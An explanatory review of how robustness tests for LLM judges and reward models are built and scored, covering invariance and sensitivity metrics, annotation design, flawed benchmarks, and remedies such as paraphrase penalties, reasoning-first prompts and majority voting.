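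Even when context is available, a judge's criteria for irony may differ from the dataset's. Casanova and colleagues tested the same nine models on an irony dataset and a dataset of subjective sentences, and pooled most of the results. A definition raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, while four labelled examples raised it to 78.8%. Examples may convey a dataset's criteria better than a definition does. The correlation between a model's own description and its accuracy was 0.34, based on only 18 combinations of model and dataset. The pooled figures also don't show how much of the effect concerns irony.

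The negation studies are harder to apply to sarcasm, which usually contains no word that could trigger the mechanism they describe. But the GPT models whose explanations of ironic remarks contradicted their own "yes" showed a similar gap between reasoning and label. Researchers could test whether the cause is the same with an experiment like the polarity swap. They would record the judge's hidden state while it reads a story where "Great plan" is sarcastic, copy part of that state into its reading of a story where the remark is sincere, and check whether the grade changes.

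## How is a robustness test for a judge built?

Robustness tests for judges derive from two methods published in 2020 for ordinary language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, CheckList, which borrows from software engineering. A tester lists what a model should be able to do and writes small tests for each ability, instead of computing one accuracy figure.

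CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) compares it to a unit test in software. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues filled a template with word lists to get sentences like "I don't like the food", then counted how often a sentiment model got them wrong. In an invariance test, they changed the name of a place in a sentence, which should not change the predicted sentiment. In a directional test, they added a negative phrase, which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

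The other method is the contrast set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset builders edit their test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct answer. Most of the wording stays the same, so a model that relies on familiar phrases will tend to repeat its old answer. Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

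Invariance (S) and sensitivity (R) apply the same ideas to judges, and Chen and colleagues credit CheckList with the distinction. They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured a judge's sensitivity before. That claim is too strong, because the FBI checklist tested judges with both harmful and harmless edits in 2024. Chen and colleagues' contribution is a stricter way of deciding which verdict is correct.

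### Choosing the criterion and writing the edits

The tester first writes down one criterion and keeps it fixed, because the same edit can be harmless under one criterion but not under another. The tester also decides at this stage what result would prove them wrong. Before measuring anything, Chen and colleagues predicted an S of 0.88 and an R of 0.41, and agreed to give up their main claim if R was above 0.75 at a similar S.

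The next step is to write two lists of edits, one that preserves meaning and one that changes it. The meaning-preserving list should include changes that are known to sway judges, such as extra length and formatting, because stability under edits that nobody expected to matter is weak evidence of robustness. The edits in both lists should also change similar amounts of text. If the meaning-changing edits were all much larger, a judge that reacted only to the amount of changed text would look sensitive to meaning.

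A language model can write the edited versions. Chen and colleagues told their model to make exactly one change, add no facts, avoid phrases such as "this study", and keep the length within 10% of the original. The checking model and the judges came from other families, so no model family graded its own work. This process removed 24.2% of the pairs before any person saw them, mostly because the length had changed too much.

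### Who decides that the verdict should change?

A model shouldn't decide whether an edit is harmless. If it misses that "may" was removed, it will label the edit harmless, and a judge that misses the same change will be scored as correct.

Chen and colleagues therefore left it to their three annotators, who each labelled all 478 pairs. Each pair appeared as sentences A and B in random order, together with the evidence. The annotators didn't know which sentence was the original or what kind of edit to expect. Harmless and meaning-changing edits were mixed, because an annotator who recognised a batch of harmless ones could have answered without reading. For each pair, the annotators chose one of four answers: A claims more than the evidence supports, B does, neither does, or the context isn't enough to tell. They also had to quote the words that claimed too much and say whether both sentences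 stated the same facts.

The students who checked the FBI edits compared each altered answer with the original and knew which was which. This comparison can catch an edit that obviously failed, but a reviewer who knows the intended answer may accept a doubtful edit.

Annotators also need written rules for borderline cases. Chen and colleagues explain in their rules that deleting words can enlarge a claim, as when "results suggest M may reduce noise" becomes "M reduces noise". A general statement is not an overclaim if the evidence supports it.

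A pair stayed in the test only if most annotators gave the answer the edit was designed to produce. This filter kept 246 of 288 meaning-changing edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones. Among the meaning-changing types, edits that turned a single observation into a lasting property were kept least often, at 26 of 45. The annotators mostly agreed with each other about these edits, but they often agreed that the claim hadn't changed. Without the filter, a judge would have lost points for correctly keeping its verdict on those pairs.

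The test's builders can also drop a whole type of edit. Chen and colleagues decided in advance to keep only the types on which annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. They used raw agreement because kappa can be misleading when one answer is nearly always right. On formal rewrites, for example, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.324.

Both types of edit that added length failed this requirement, with agreement of 68.9% and 40.4%. The S of 0.945 that Chen and colleagues report is therefore not evidence that their judges ignore length, which they had planned to test.

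### A worked example

Suppose a tester ends up with 100 meaning-preserving and 100 meaning-changing edits. The judge grades the original and the edited version of each in separate prompts. It flips on 6 of the harmless edits and on 32 of the others, so S = 94/100 = 0.94 and R = 32/100 = 0.32. An approximate 95% interval for a share *p* measured on *n* independent items is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

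For R, this gives 0.32 ± 0.09, or about 0.23 to 0.41. For S, it gives about 0.89 to 0.99. (The formula is less accurate near 0 and 1, where the alternative Wilson interval is better. It gives 0.88 to 0.97 for S.)

These intervals are too narrow if several edits come from the same sentence, because a judge that gets one version of a sentence wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Suppose the 100 meaning-changing edits come from 25 sentences, four from each, and the results for edits of the same sentence have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the interval for R widens to about 0.19 to 0.45. Testers usually get such intervals by repeatedly drawing sentences at random, each with all its edits, and recalculating R each time.

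This grouping is easy to get wrong. An earlier analysis by Bellibatlu and colleagues was meant to group items by source document, but for two of the four JudgeSense tasks the program grouped them by item and mislabeled the result. Fixing the error barely changed the intervals.

The tester also has to send the original prompts again, unchanged, to measure noise. If 4 of 100 verdicts differ on the repeat, noise could account for about 4 of the 6 flips on harmless edits. The remaining 2 are too few to show that the judge reacts to harmless wording changes. Noise could also account for about 4 of the 32 flips on meaning-changing edits, so the judge responds to the change in meaning in roughly 28 cases.

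Some of this noise may come from the company that hosts the model. Services that offer many models through one connection can send the same request to different hosts, which may run compressed versions of the model. Chen and colleagues assigned each judge a single host and repeated any request that went to a different one.

The test also needs a rule for refusals. One JudgeSense judge declined about a quarter of the medical relevance prompts. If a refusal counted as a verdict, a judge that refused everything would have a perfect S. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude pairs with a refusal and report the number of refusals separately, including those where the judge refused under only one of the two wordings.

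A hundred edits of each kind may not be enough. JudgeSense used 130 to 250 items per task, yet 36 of the 87 results the team considered interpretable were smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. For results that small, the test had too few items to establish whether the judge is stable.

### Why judges are compared at equal S

Averaging S and R hides what kind of judge produced them:

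| Judge | S | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its verdict | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin after every edit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The judge in the example | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. For example, S + R − 1 is zero for the first three judges and 0.26 for the last. But a developer still needs both S and R, because S + R − 1 is also 0.26 for a judge with the opposite fault, whose S is 0.32 and R is 0.94.

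Real judges can come close to the second row. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that when Llama 3 70B had a reference answer, it gave full marks to only 1% of answers with factual errors. That made it look like the best judge in the test, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites.

Comparing two judges by R alone can be just as misleading, because R depends on the pass mark. A pass mark far from the grades a judge usually gives will produce few flips of any kind, and one in the middle of them will produce many. Here are two invented judges:

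| Pass mark | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the judge's usual grades | S 0.96, R 0.20 | S 0.96, R 0.30 |
| Slightly below them | S 0.90, R 0.35 | S 0.90, R 0.50 |
| Among them | S 0.70, R 0.60 | S 0.70, R 0.75 |

Judge B is better in every row. But if A used the last pass mark and B the first, A's R would be 0.60 and B's only 0.30. To compare the judges fairly, the tester can set each one's pass mark so that both have an S of 0.90. The tester should choose the pass mark on one set of items and measure R on another, since a pass mark picked for its good results will look slightly better than it is.

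Changing a judge's prompt can have the same effect as changing its pass mark. The rubric that made GPT-4-Turbo steadier on the FBI checklist's harmless rewrites also made it miss more errors, and much of the gain therefore came from reacting less to any change in the text.

### The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense

The first version of JudgeSense had 75 items. Bellibatlu and colleagues described them as coming from existing benchmarks, but they were written directly into the program. In every item that asked the judge to choose between two answers, the correct one came first. As a result, a judge that always answered "A" would get all of these items right, and most judges gave perfectly consistent verdicts on them.

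This version also contained the factuality instruction with reversed polarity, which asked whether a response contained errors. Every judge had almost the same flip rate, which was the clue to this fault. Judges normally differ, so such similar rates suggest a fault in the test.

The team rebuilt the benchmark from human-labelled data and showed each pair of answers in both orders. The new version also had faults at first. The program alternated correct and incorrect statements in step with its rotation through the instructions, so the choice of instructions revealed whether a statement was correct. Some chatbot responses appeared in several pairs with contradictory labels, so a consistent judge was marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

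The team had also removed some preference items so that the longer response would win exactly half the time, but it chose which items to remove by how closely the human voters had agreed. Afterwards, the voters were unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in the other. As a result, a judge that did better on close calls would have seemed to prefer longer or shorter responses.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found these faults by checking how well a program could do without understanding the text. They now publish such programs' scores with the benchmark. A program that always chooses A is right 50.0% of the time. One that chooses the longer text is right 48.2% of the time on relevance and 50.8% on preference. One that chooses the passage sharing more words with the question is right 54.0% of the time, which could be due to chance.

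### Harmless padding that added claims

Chen and colleagues wanted an edit that only made a sentence longer. The model that wrote the edits added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". The second phrase adds the claim that a finding is widely accepted, which the evidence may not support. In 31 of the 46 pairs in the first batch, most annotators thought that one version claimed too much. A judge would have been right to lower its grade for those pairs, but the test would have counted the change as instability.

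Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a simple program that rejected a fixed list of phrases did, reducing the number to 5 of 46. The annotators still disagreed about another kind of added text, which restated a term more precisely. One annotator thought this changed the claim in 32 of 46 pairs, while the other two almost never thought so.

Chen and colleagues later added a rule that such restatements are harmless. Their example turns "aerosols" into "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". Many aerosols are natural, so this looks like a new claim unless the source defines the word that way. The annotator who objected may therefore have been right.

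### A length control that favoured short answers

RewardBench's designers knew that reward models tend to favor long responses. According to Chen and colleagues, they tried to control for this by making sure that the winning responses were no longer than the losing ones. This can't be true of every pair, because the winner is longer in 40.3% of the released pairs. Always picking the shorter response is right in the other 59.7%, so the control shifted the advantage to models that favor short responses.

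Test builders can avoid this by making the longer response the better one in half the pairs. RM-Bench, another test for reward models, instead includes each response in three styles and compares the responses in every combination of styles, so a preference for one style helps on some comparisons and hurts on others.

### How much can surface features reproduce?

Chen and colleagues used the surface-feature predictors mentioned earlier to check several public datasets for such shortcuts. The predictors were three simple programs. One used only the length, another used ten counts, such as the number of punctuation marks, digits or hedging words, and the third used strings of three to five characters. None of them had access to the evidence or could follow an argument. The researchers trained each program on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, keeping items from the same source together.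 They also trained each one on shuffled labels to check that it then did no better than chance.

The table shows the best program's results. The program received one response at a time in the "single" column and both responses in the other two columns.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Kappa, single | Kappa, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
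| RewardBench | design of the pair | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | design of the pair | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | design of the pair | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | human ratings | 0.068 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues' comparison set | design of the pair | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

Surface features alone reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels on the public pairs. The paper gives this range for five datasets, but HelpSteer2 has no pairs, so the range comes from four. The last row is a dataset from some of the same researchers. In it, the way a response was produced determined both its label and its style, so a judge could score almost 100% without understanding the responses.

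Chen and colleagues' numbers don't support their further claim that the problem appears mainly when the program sees pairs, and that testing single responses makes the datasets look sound. They report the single-response results as kappa and the paired results as accuracy, which makes the paired results look much larger. When both are given as kappa, RewardBench and RM-Bench are easier to predict from single responses than from pairs.

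The main finding still matters for anyone who uses these labels to validate a judge, because a judge that agrees with 70% of MT-Bench's votes does only slightly better than a program that uses only surface features. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the gap between the agreement reached by people and by surface features, since only agreement within that gap can show that a judge understands more than the surface.

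The labels could still be right, since better answers may look different from worse ones. The shortcuts also seem to differ between datasets. In the two cases where the researchers could test a program on a dataset it hadn't learned from, kappa fell to 0.157 and 0.109.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Most developers don't have time to build all this themselves. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, wrote the Judge Reliability Harness, free software that automates much of it. The program takes a set of graded responses and produces altered versions. It rewrites some to break the rubric, which should change the verdict, and changes only the layout, wording or length of others, which should not. It also repeats identical prompts and creates examples for each level of a rating scale. A person can accept, edit or reject each item.

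Dev and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The judges give a yes/no verdict on HarmBench and FORTRESS, which cover harmful requests, and rate the school essays in Persuade from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over all four.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text repeated | 83% | 68% | 38% |
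| Layout changed (three versions) | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% | 35% to 53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter version | 73% | – | 48% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 50% | 63% | – |

These figures are not values of S and R, because the harness compares each verdict with the label the item should have, not with the judge's earlier verdict. A judge that always rates an essay 4 when the correct rating is 5 fails every one of these tests, even though its rating never changes. This explains how the judges could do worse on identical essays than on paraphrased ones.

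Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout impair judges more than changes in wording do. The HarmBench results fit this, but on FORTRESS the judges did worse on paraphrases than on any change of layout. On Persuade, they got about as many unchanged essays wrong as changed ones. To isolate the effect of layout, the harness would have to compare each judge's verdict on the reformatted text with its verdict on the original.

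The tests are also very small. The paper reports ten items per test for these three benchmarks, although the HarmBench percentages suggest fifteen. A judge that gets 5 of 10 right could have a true accuracy from about 24% to 76%. That range is too wide to support the paper's suggestion that Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four judges, tends to be the most reliable.

The reviewers accepted all the altered texts for these benchmarks without changes. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who didn't know the intended answer, rejected about 15% of meaning-changing edits and half of the harmless ones. The edits were different, but the contrast is a reason for caution about quick reviews by people who can see the expected label. GPT-4o mini wrote the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and the judges included models from both families, so the models used to build the test weren't fully separate from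 those being tested.

A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents carrying out harmful multi-step tasks. The reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records that were meant to break the rubric. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each recognised 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11. But Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records that satisfied the rubric, while the other three flagged only 1. Opus had replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning often contradicted its score. The replacement made the test easier to run, but a developer who uses Sonnet as a judge would want to know how often its reasoning and score disagree.

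### Designing items for irony

The irony studies described earlier mostly test whether models can label or explain irony. Testing whether a judge grades an ironic reply by its intended meaning requires different items, which the same procedure can produce.

Each item could consist of one message and three replies. For example, a student might write that they will keep the only copy of their thesis on a borrowed USB stick. The criterion is whether the reply advises against this plan.

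| Version | Reply | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Good idea, a USB stick is a safe place for a thesis. | no |
| Ironic | Good idea, nobody has ever lost a USB stick. | yes |
| Openly negated | That is not a good idea, because people lose USB sticks. | yes |

The judge should give the ironic and negated replies the same verdict, and the sincere reply the opposite one. A judge that answers "no" to the sincere reply, "no" to the ironic one and "yes" to the negated one has taken the irony literally. A judge that answers "no" to all three has also missed the explicit negation, so its problem isn't specific to irony. A judge that answers "yes" to all three may be grading the plan, which is bad, instead of the reply.

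The criterion shouldn't depend on tone. If the judge were scoring politeness, it could be right to give the ironic and negated replies different verdicts even if it understood both.

People need to confirm the intended reading. Each annotator should see the student's message with only one of the replies, because seeing all three would reveal which is ironic. The question should be whether the writer thinks the plan is good, because asking whether the reply is sarcastic would give a hint. If five annotators guessed at random, at least four would choose the intended answer 19% of the time. Requiring all five to choose it lowers this to 3%.

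A strict rule on annotator agreement will remove many items, since annotators often disagree about sarcasm. The remaining items will show how a judge handles clear irony. The tester could keep the disputed items in a separate group, but these have no correct verdict, so they can only show how consistent the judge is.

A judge might also take a shortcut by reacting to exaggerations such as "nobody has ever", which ironic replies often contain. To check for this, a few extra items could use exactly the same reply after different messages. "Now that's a backup plan" is ironic if the student has one USB stick and probably sincere if they have three copies in different places. A judge could get these items right by grading only the plan, but the sets of three would expose that.

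The judge should get the normal grading prompt, with no mention of irony. In a separate run, the tester can ask it directly whether each writer means what they say. Suppose that, out of 100 replies of each kind, the judge gives the correct verdict on 95 sincere, 93 negated and 61 ironic ones, but recognises 90 of the ironic replies when asked. In at least 29 cases, it can recognise the irony but still grades the reply as if it were sincere. A developer could then try a prompt that tells the judge to work out the writer's meaning first, and use the sincere replies to check that it doesn't start misreading them as ironic.

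## What makes a judge less brittle, and by how much?

A developer with a brittle judge can retrain it, change its prompt, run it several times or switch to a stronger model. Any of these can raise invariance (S) simply by making the judge react less to every edit, as the rubric prompt did for GPT-4-Turbo on the FBI checklist. Researchers therefore need to measure sensitivity (R) too, but most have measured only S or benchmark accuracy, which is different from both S and R.

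### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They started from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each one. For a response *y* with rating *s* and paraphrase *ỹ*, training minimises:

(RM(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(RM(*x*, *y*) − RM(*x*, *ỹ*))²

The first term penalises a score that is far from the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions, weighted by α, which is set to 10. If the rating is 3 and the model scores the response 3.5 and the paraphrase 3.0, the loss is 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75, of which 2.5 comes from the difference between the two scores.

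The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after the reWordBench edits, and the drop in percentage points.

| Category | Standard training | Drop | With the penalty | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

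The drop in accuracy shrank in every category, partly because the new model was less accurate on the original items. On Chat Hard, where the responses differ in subtle ways, the drop roughly halved. But accuracy after the edits rose by only 3.6 points, and the rest of the reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original items. On safety, the new model had a smaller drop but was less accurate both before and after the edits.

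The penalty should have helped most with paraphrasing, but on Chat Hard it barely reduced the drop after paraphrasing (from 6.6 points to 6.4), while the average drop for the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the training carried over to edits the model had never seen, and the higher accuracy after edits in three of the four categories supports this.

They did not measure R, and the penalty could lower it. Llama's paraphrases don't always keep the meaning. If a paraphrase drops a "may", the penalty trains the reward model to score the two versions alike, which is the fault Chen and colleagues found in judges. There is some indirect evidence that the model still scores better responses higher. When Wu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 responses, its picks beat those of the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons. But the judge in those comparisons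 was Llama 3 70B, which also generated the paraphrases.

### Crome: training on both kinds of edit

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that aims at both S and R. For R, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

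For S, the reward model learns to score certain pairs as ties. These pairs are not one answer in two styles, as one might expect. Crome takes two different answers and puts them under an unrelated question. A true and a false reply about a refund are equally useless to someone who asked how to boil an egg, so any difference in their scores must come from something irrelevant, such as length or tone. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), the loss for a tie is:

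−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models that are built on Gemma 2 9B and compare two responses directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
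| Standard | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome raised average accuracy on the original items. On Chat Hard, it beat standard training in all six combinations of base model and scoring method that Srivastava and colleagues tried, but lost to RRM in three. Its advantage is therefore least certain where responses differ most subtly.

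The evidence on S is weaker than the headline result suggests. Crome outperformed the other methods on 21 of 23 reWordBench edits. Srivastava and colleagues recreated these edits because Wu and colleagues had not yet released the benchmark. But Crome still lost 19.8% of its accuracy under the edits, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead over RRM on the edited items was already there on the originals.

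The tie pairs seem to help, because every version of Crome that included them did better than the version without. Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's content.

We can only infer Crome's effect on R from its benchmark accuracy, and the responses in a RewardBench pair usually differ in many ways. The effect could also be limited to the kinds of change in Crome's training data, just as NegBLEURT learned to detect negations but not replaced numbers.

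### Reasoning before the verdict

Developers who use a commercial judge usually can't retrain it, but they can change its prompt and settings. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared several such changes on three small Qwen 3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The table shows the results for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. The average covers all four RewardBench categories, and computation is measured relative to a plain verdict.

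| Method | Chat Hard | Safety | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 60.1% | 84.2% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Repeated verdicts combined | 61.7% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first | 78.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning gave the largest average gain for less than twice the computation. A rubric worked better on safety, where the judge has to apply a specific policy. Reasoning also raised the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, by almost 20 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning tasks, but that model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and safety.

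Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the judge kept its verdict in 91% of cases with reasoning and 83% without. When another model lengthened the losing response, the figures were 83% and 74%. Average consistency rose for all six kinds of change, though consistency fell slightly in a few individual categories. Most of the changes added irrelevant information, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one response. The results therefore show that reasoning can raise S, but not whether it helps with reworded instructions.

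The study didn't test minimal edits that change meaning, so it didn't measure R. The gain on Chat Hard is encouraging, but a judge can get better at choosing between two separate responses and still fail to notice when an edit removes the word "may" from a sentence.

The FBI checklist did test both, though with an older model that wrote a short explanation instead of reasoning at length. When GPT-4-Turbo had to explain its score, it caught more negated facts but also reacted to more harmless rewrites. In the choice format, it did worse on both.

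Han and Kim asked their judges for a one-sentence reason before each verdict. This raised the average agreement (kappa) between judges from different companies from 0.71 to 0.78 on English items and from 0.55 to 0.64 on Korean ones. Agreement measures neither S nor R, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly described the counsellor's summary in its reason but still marked it as a violation.

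The paired examples in the same study also slightly raised agreement on negated items in both languages, perhaps because an example shows the required behaviour directly.

### Why repeated voting leaves blind spots in place

Another common remedy is to send the same prompt several times and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan tested this by having GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 votes to 95%.

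Pairs varied widely around these averages. For the 14 most stable pairs, three votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. Ordinary comparisons may need fewer votes, because the responses in each of these pairs were similar in quality.

An easier first step is to lower the randomness setting. With the setting at zero, the share of verdicts that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

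The 95% measures how often the judge agrees with its own usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan describes the remaining verdicts as incorrect, but nobody established which response in each pair was better.

Majority voting makes a judge more likely to return its usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. Suppose a judge has a fixed chance of noticing that a claim has lost its "may", and its votes are independent. The table shows how often the judge would notice in a majority of 11 votes.

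| Chance that one vote notices | Chance that the majority notices |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 1% |

A judge that detects the change one time in five would almost never detect it after voting. Chen and colleagues argue that voting has no predictable effect on R, because S and R are independent. This is right in general, because the effect depends on how the misses are distributed. Voting leaves R the same if the judge always detects some edits and always misses the rest, but lowers R if the judge detects most edits only occasionally.

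The Qwen results suggest that many errors recur from run to run. Combining repeated verdicts tripled the compute but raised average accuracy by less than one point, while reasoning raised it by more than ten.

A panel of different models avoids this problem only if the models miss different edits. All seven judges in Chen and colleagues' study did worse on strength edits than on scope edits, so a majority vote among them might miss much the same edits as a single judge. A developer could count an edit as detected if any judge flags it. That would raise R but lower S, because every judge's false alarms would count too.

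### Voting across different wordings

Repeating one prompt can't remove the effect of its wording. In Yagubyan's small experiment, changing the instructions sometimes changed even the majority verdict. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead combined verdicts from five wordings of the same instructions. They used five judges, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, with the randomness setting near zero.

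When the prompt stayed the same, a judge's repeated verdicts agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa was 0.40 in the results table, although the text also gives 0.24. Ten people who followed the same sets of instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. The wordings may not be fully equivalent, since annotators rated their similarity as tasks at an average of 76 out of 100.

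The next table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with human ratings on three datasets.

| Dataset | Best single wording | Average of five | Majority verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Subasic and colleagues favour the majority rule, which requires more than half of the wordings to give the same score. But that column seems to leave out the items without a majority, which are probably the hardest. Across their experiments, about 41% of items on non-binary scales had no majority. When the researchers used the average score for those items, the correlations became 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, and the majority rule beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. The gain from plain averaging, between 0.05 and 0.10, is a fairer estimate of how much it helps to use several wordings.

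They acknowledge that some of this gain may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording. Repeating one prompt at their low randomness setting would have added little, since the verdicts were nearly identical, but repeating it at a higher setting might have helped as much as varying the wording. They didn't measure S for the combined judge, which would require a second set of five wordings, and they didn't test R.

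They trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, so that the other prompts could be skipped. They estimate that this cuts the number of calls from five to about two. However, their calculation assumes that 69% of all items need only one call, when 69% is the share of *stable* items that the classifier recognises. On non-binary scales, the first verdict matches the majority only 44% of the time, and the published rates imply about three calls.

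### Do stronger models solve the problem?

The most promising result comes from Claude Opus 5.5 on Han and Kim's constructed cases. Averaged over both pairs of equivalent forms, it flipped in about 1.8% of cases with Korean items and 1.1% with English ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which flipped least often of the cheaper judges in Korean, did so in 3.8% of cases with Korean items and 5.6% with English ones.

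This doesn't show that model strength is the cause, because Han and Kim could not switch off Opus's reasoning for comparison. When they asked for a verdict without a written reason, Opus gave no answer 34% of the time, mainly because its reasoning used up the smaller space allowed. Because flip rates are so low, even the roughly 2% of answers missing from the main test on constructed cases could have included a meaningful share of the flips, if those were the hardest items.

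Newer and more expensive models aren't always steadier. In JudgeSense, Claude Opus 4.7 was only slightly less affected by rewording than Haiku when rating coherence. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite flipped more often than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in both languages.

Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and concluded that the problem persists in newer models, but their comparison doesn't show how stable GPT-5.1 is. The figures they report measure agreement between the two models, with a kappa of 0.82 on objective tasks, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. Two models can disagree about summaries even if neither changes its verdict when the wording changes.

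There is even less evidence for R. Claude Haiku 4.5 was Chen and colleagues' best judge, with an R of 0.561, and they didn't test a top model. Stronger models probably do make fewer mistakes with double negatives, but we can't infer from that whether they lower a grade when a claim loses its "may".

### Remedies for irony

Researchers have proposed several ways to help models understand irony, but they tested whether a model interprets or detects irony, not whether it grades an ironic reply correctly.

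*(RSA)²* (2025) adds the possibility of figurative speech to how a model infers what a speaker means. Its test set has 50 stories with an ironic remark and 50 altered versions in which the remark is literal, so a method that treated every remark as ironic would fail on the literal half. Each remark has four possible meanings: the literal one, the ironic one, one that merely shares words with the remark, and an unrelated one. The method partly reduced the models' preference for literal readings.

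Other methods divide the work among several model-based agents. *CAF-I* (2025) has separate agents for context, meaning and rhetoric, while *SEVADE* (2025) leaves the final decision to a small separate model. Both report better sarcasm or irony detection than earlier methods.

More analysis can't replace missing context, though. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a system that compares how positive a remark sounds with how positive people would normally be expected to sound, and treats a large gap as a sign of sarcasm. For a sarcastic remark that calls a publication "truly charming" and full of human warmth, the system gave both values as 0.80, so it classified the remark as sincere. A person who didn't know what the publication was like might do the same.

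A 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, concludes that making a model larger does not guarantee that it understands sarcasm. Some newer models have since recognised nearly all of Haman's sarcastic posts, but those were clear cases that three models had already agreed on.

The simplest change is to show the judge the conversation that led to the reply and ask what the writer meant before asking for a grade. This has not been tested on grading, and it could create new errors. For example, Gao and colleagues' prompt about mismatched emotions also made Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistake many more sincere lines for sarcasm.
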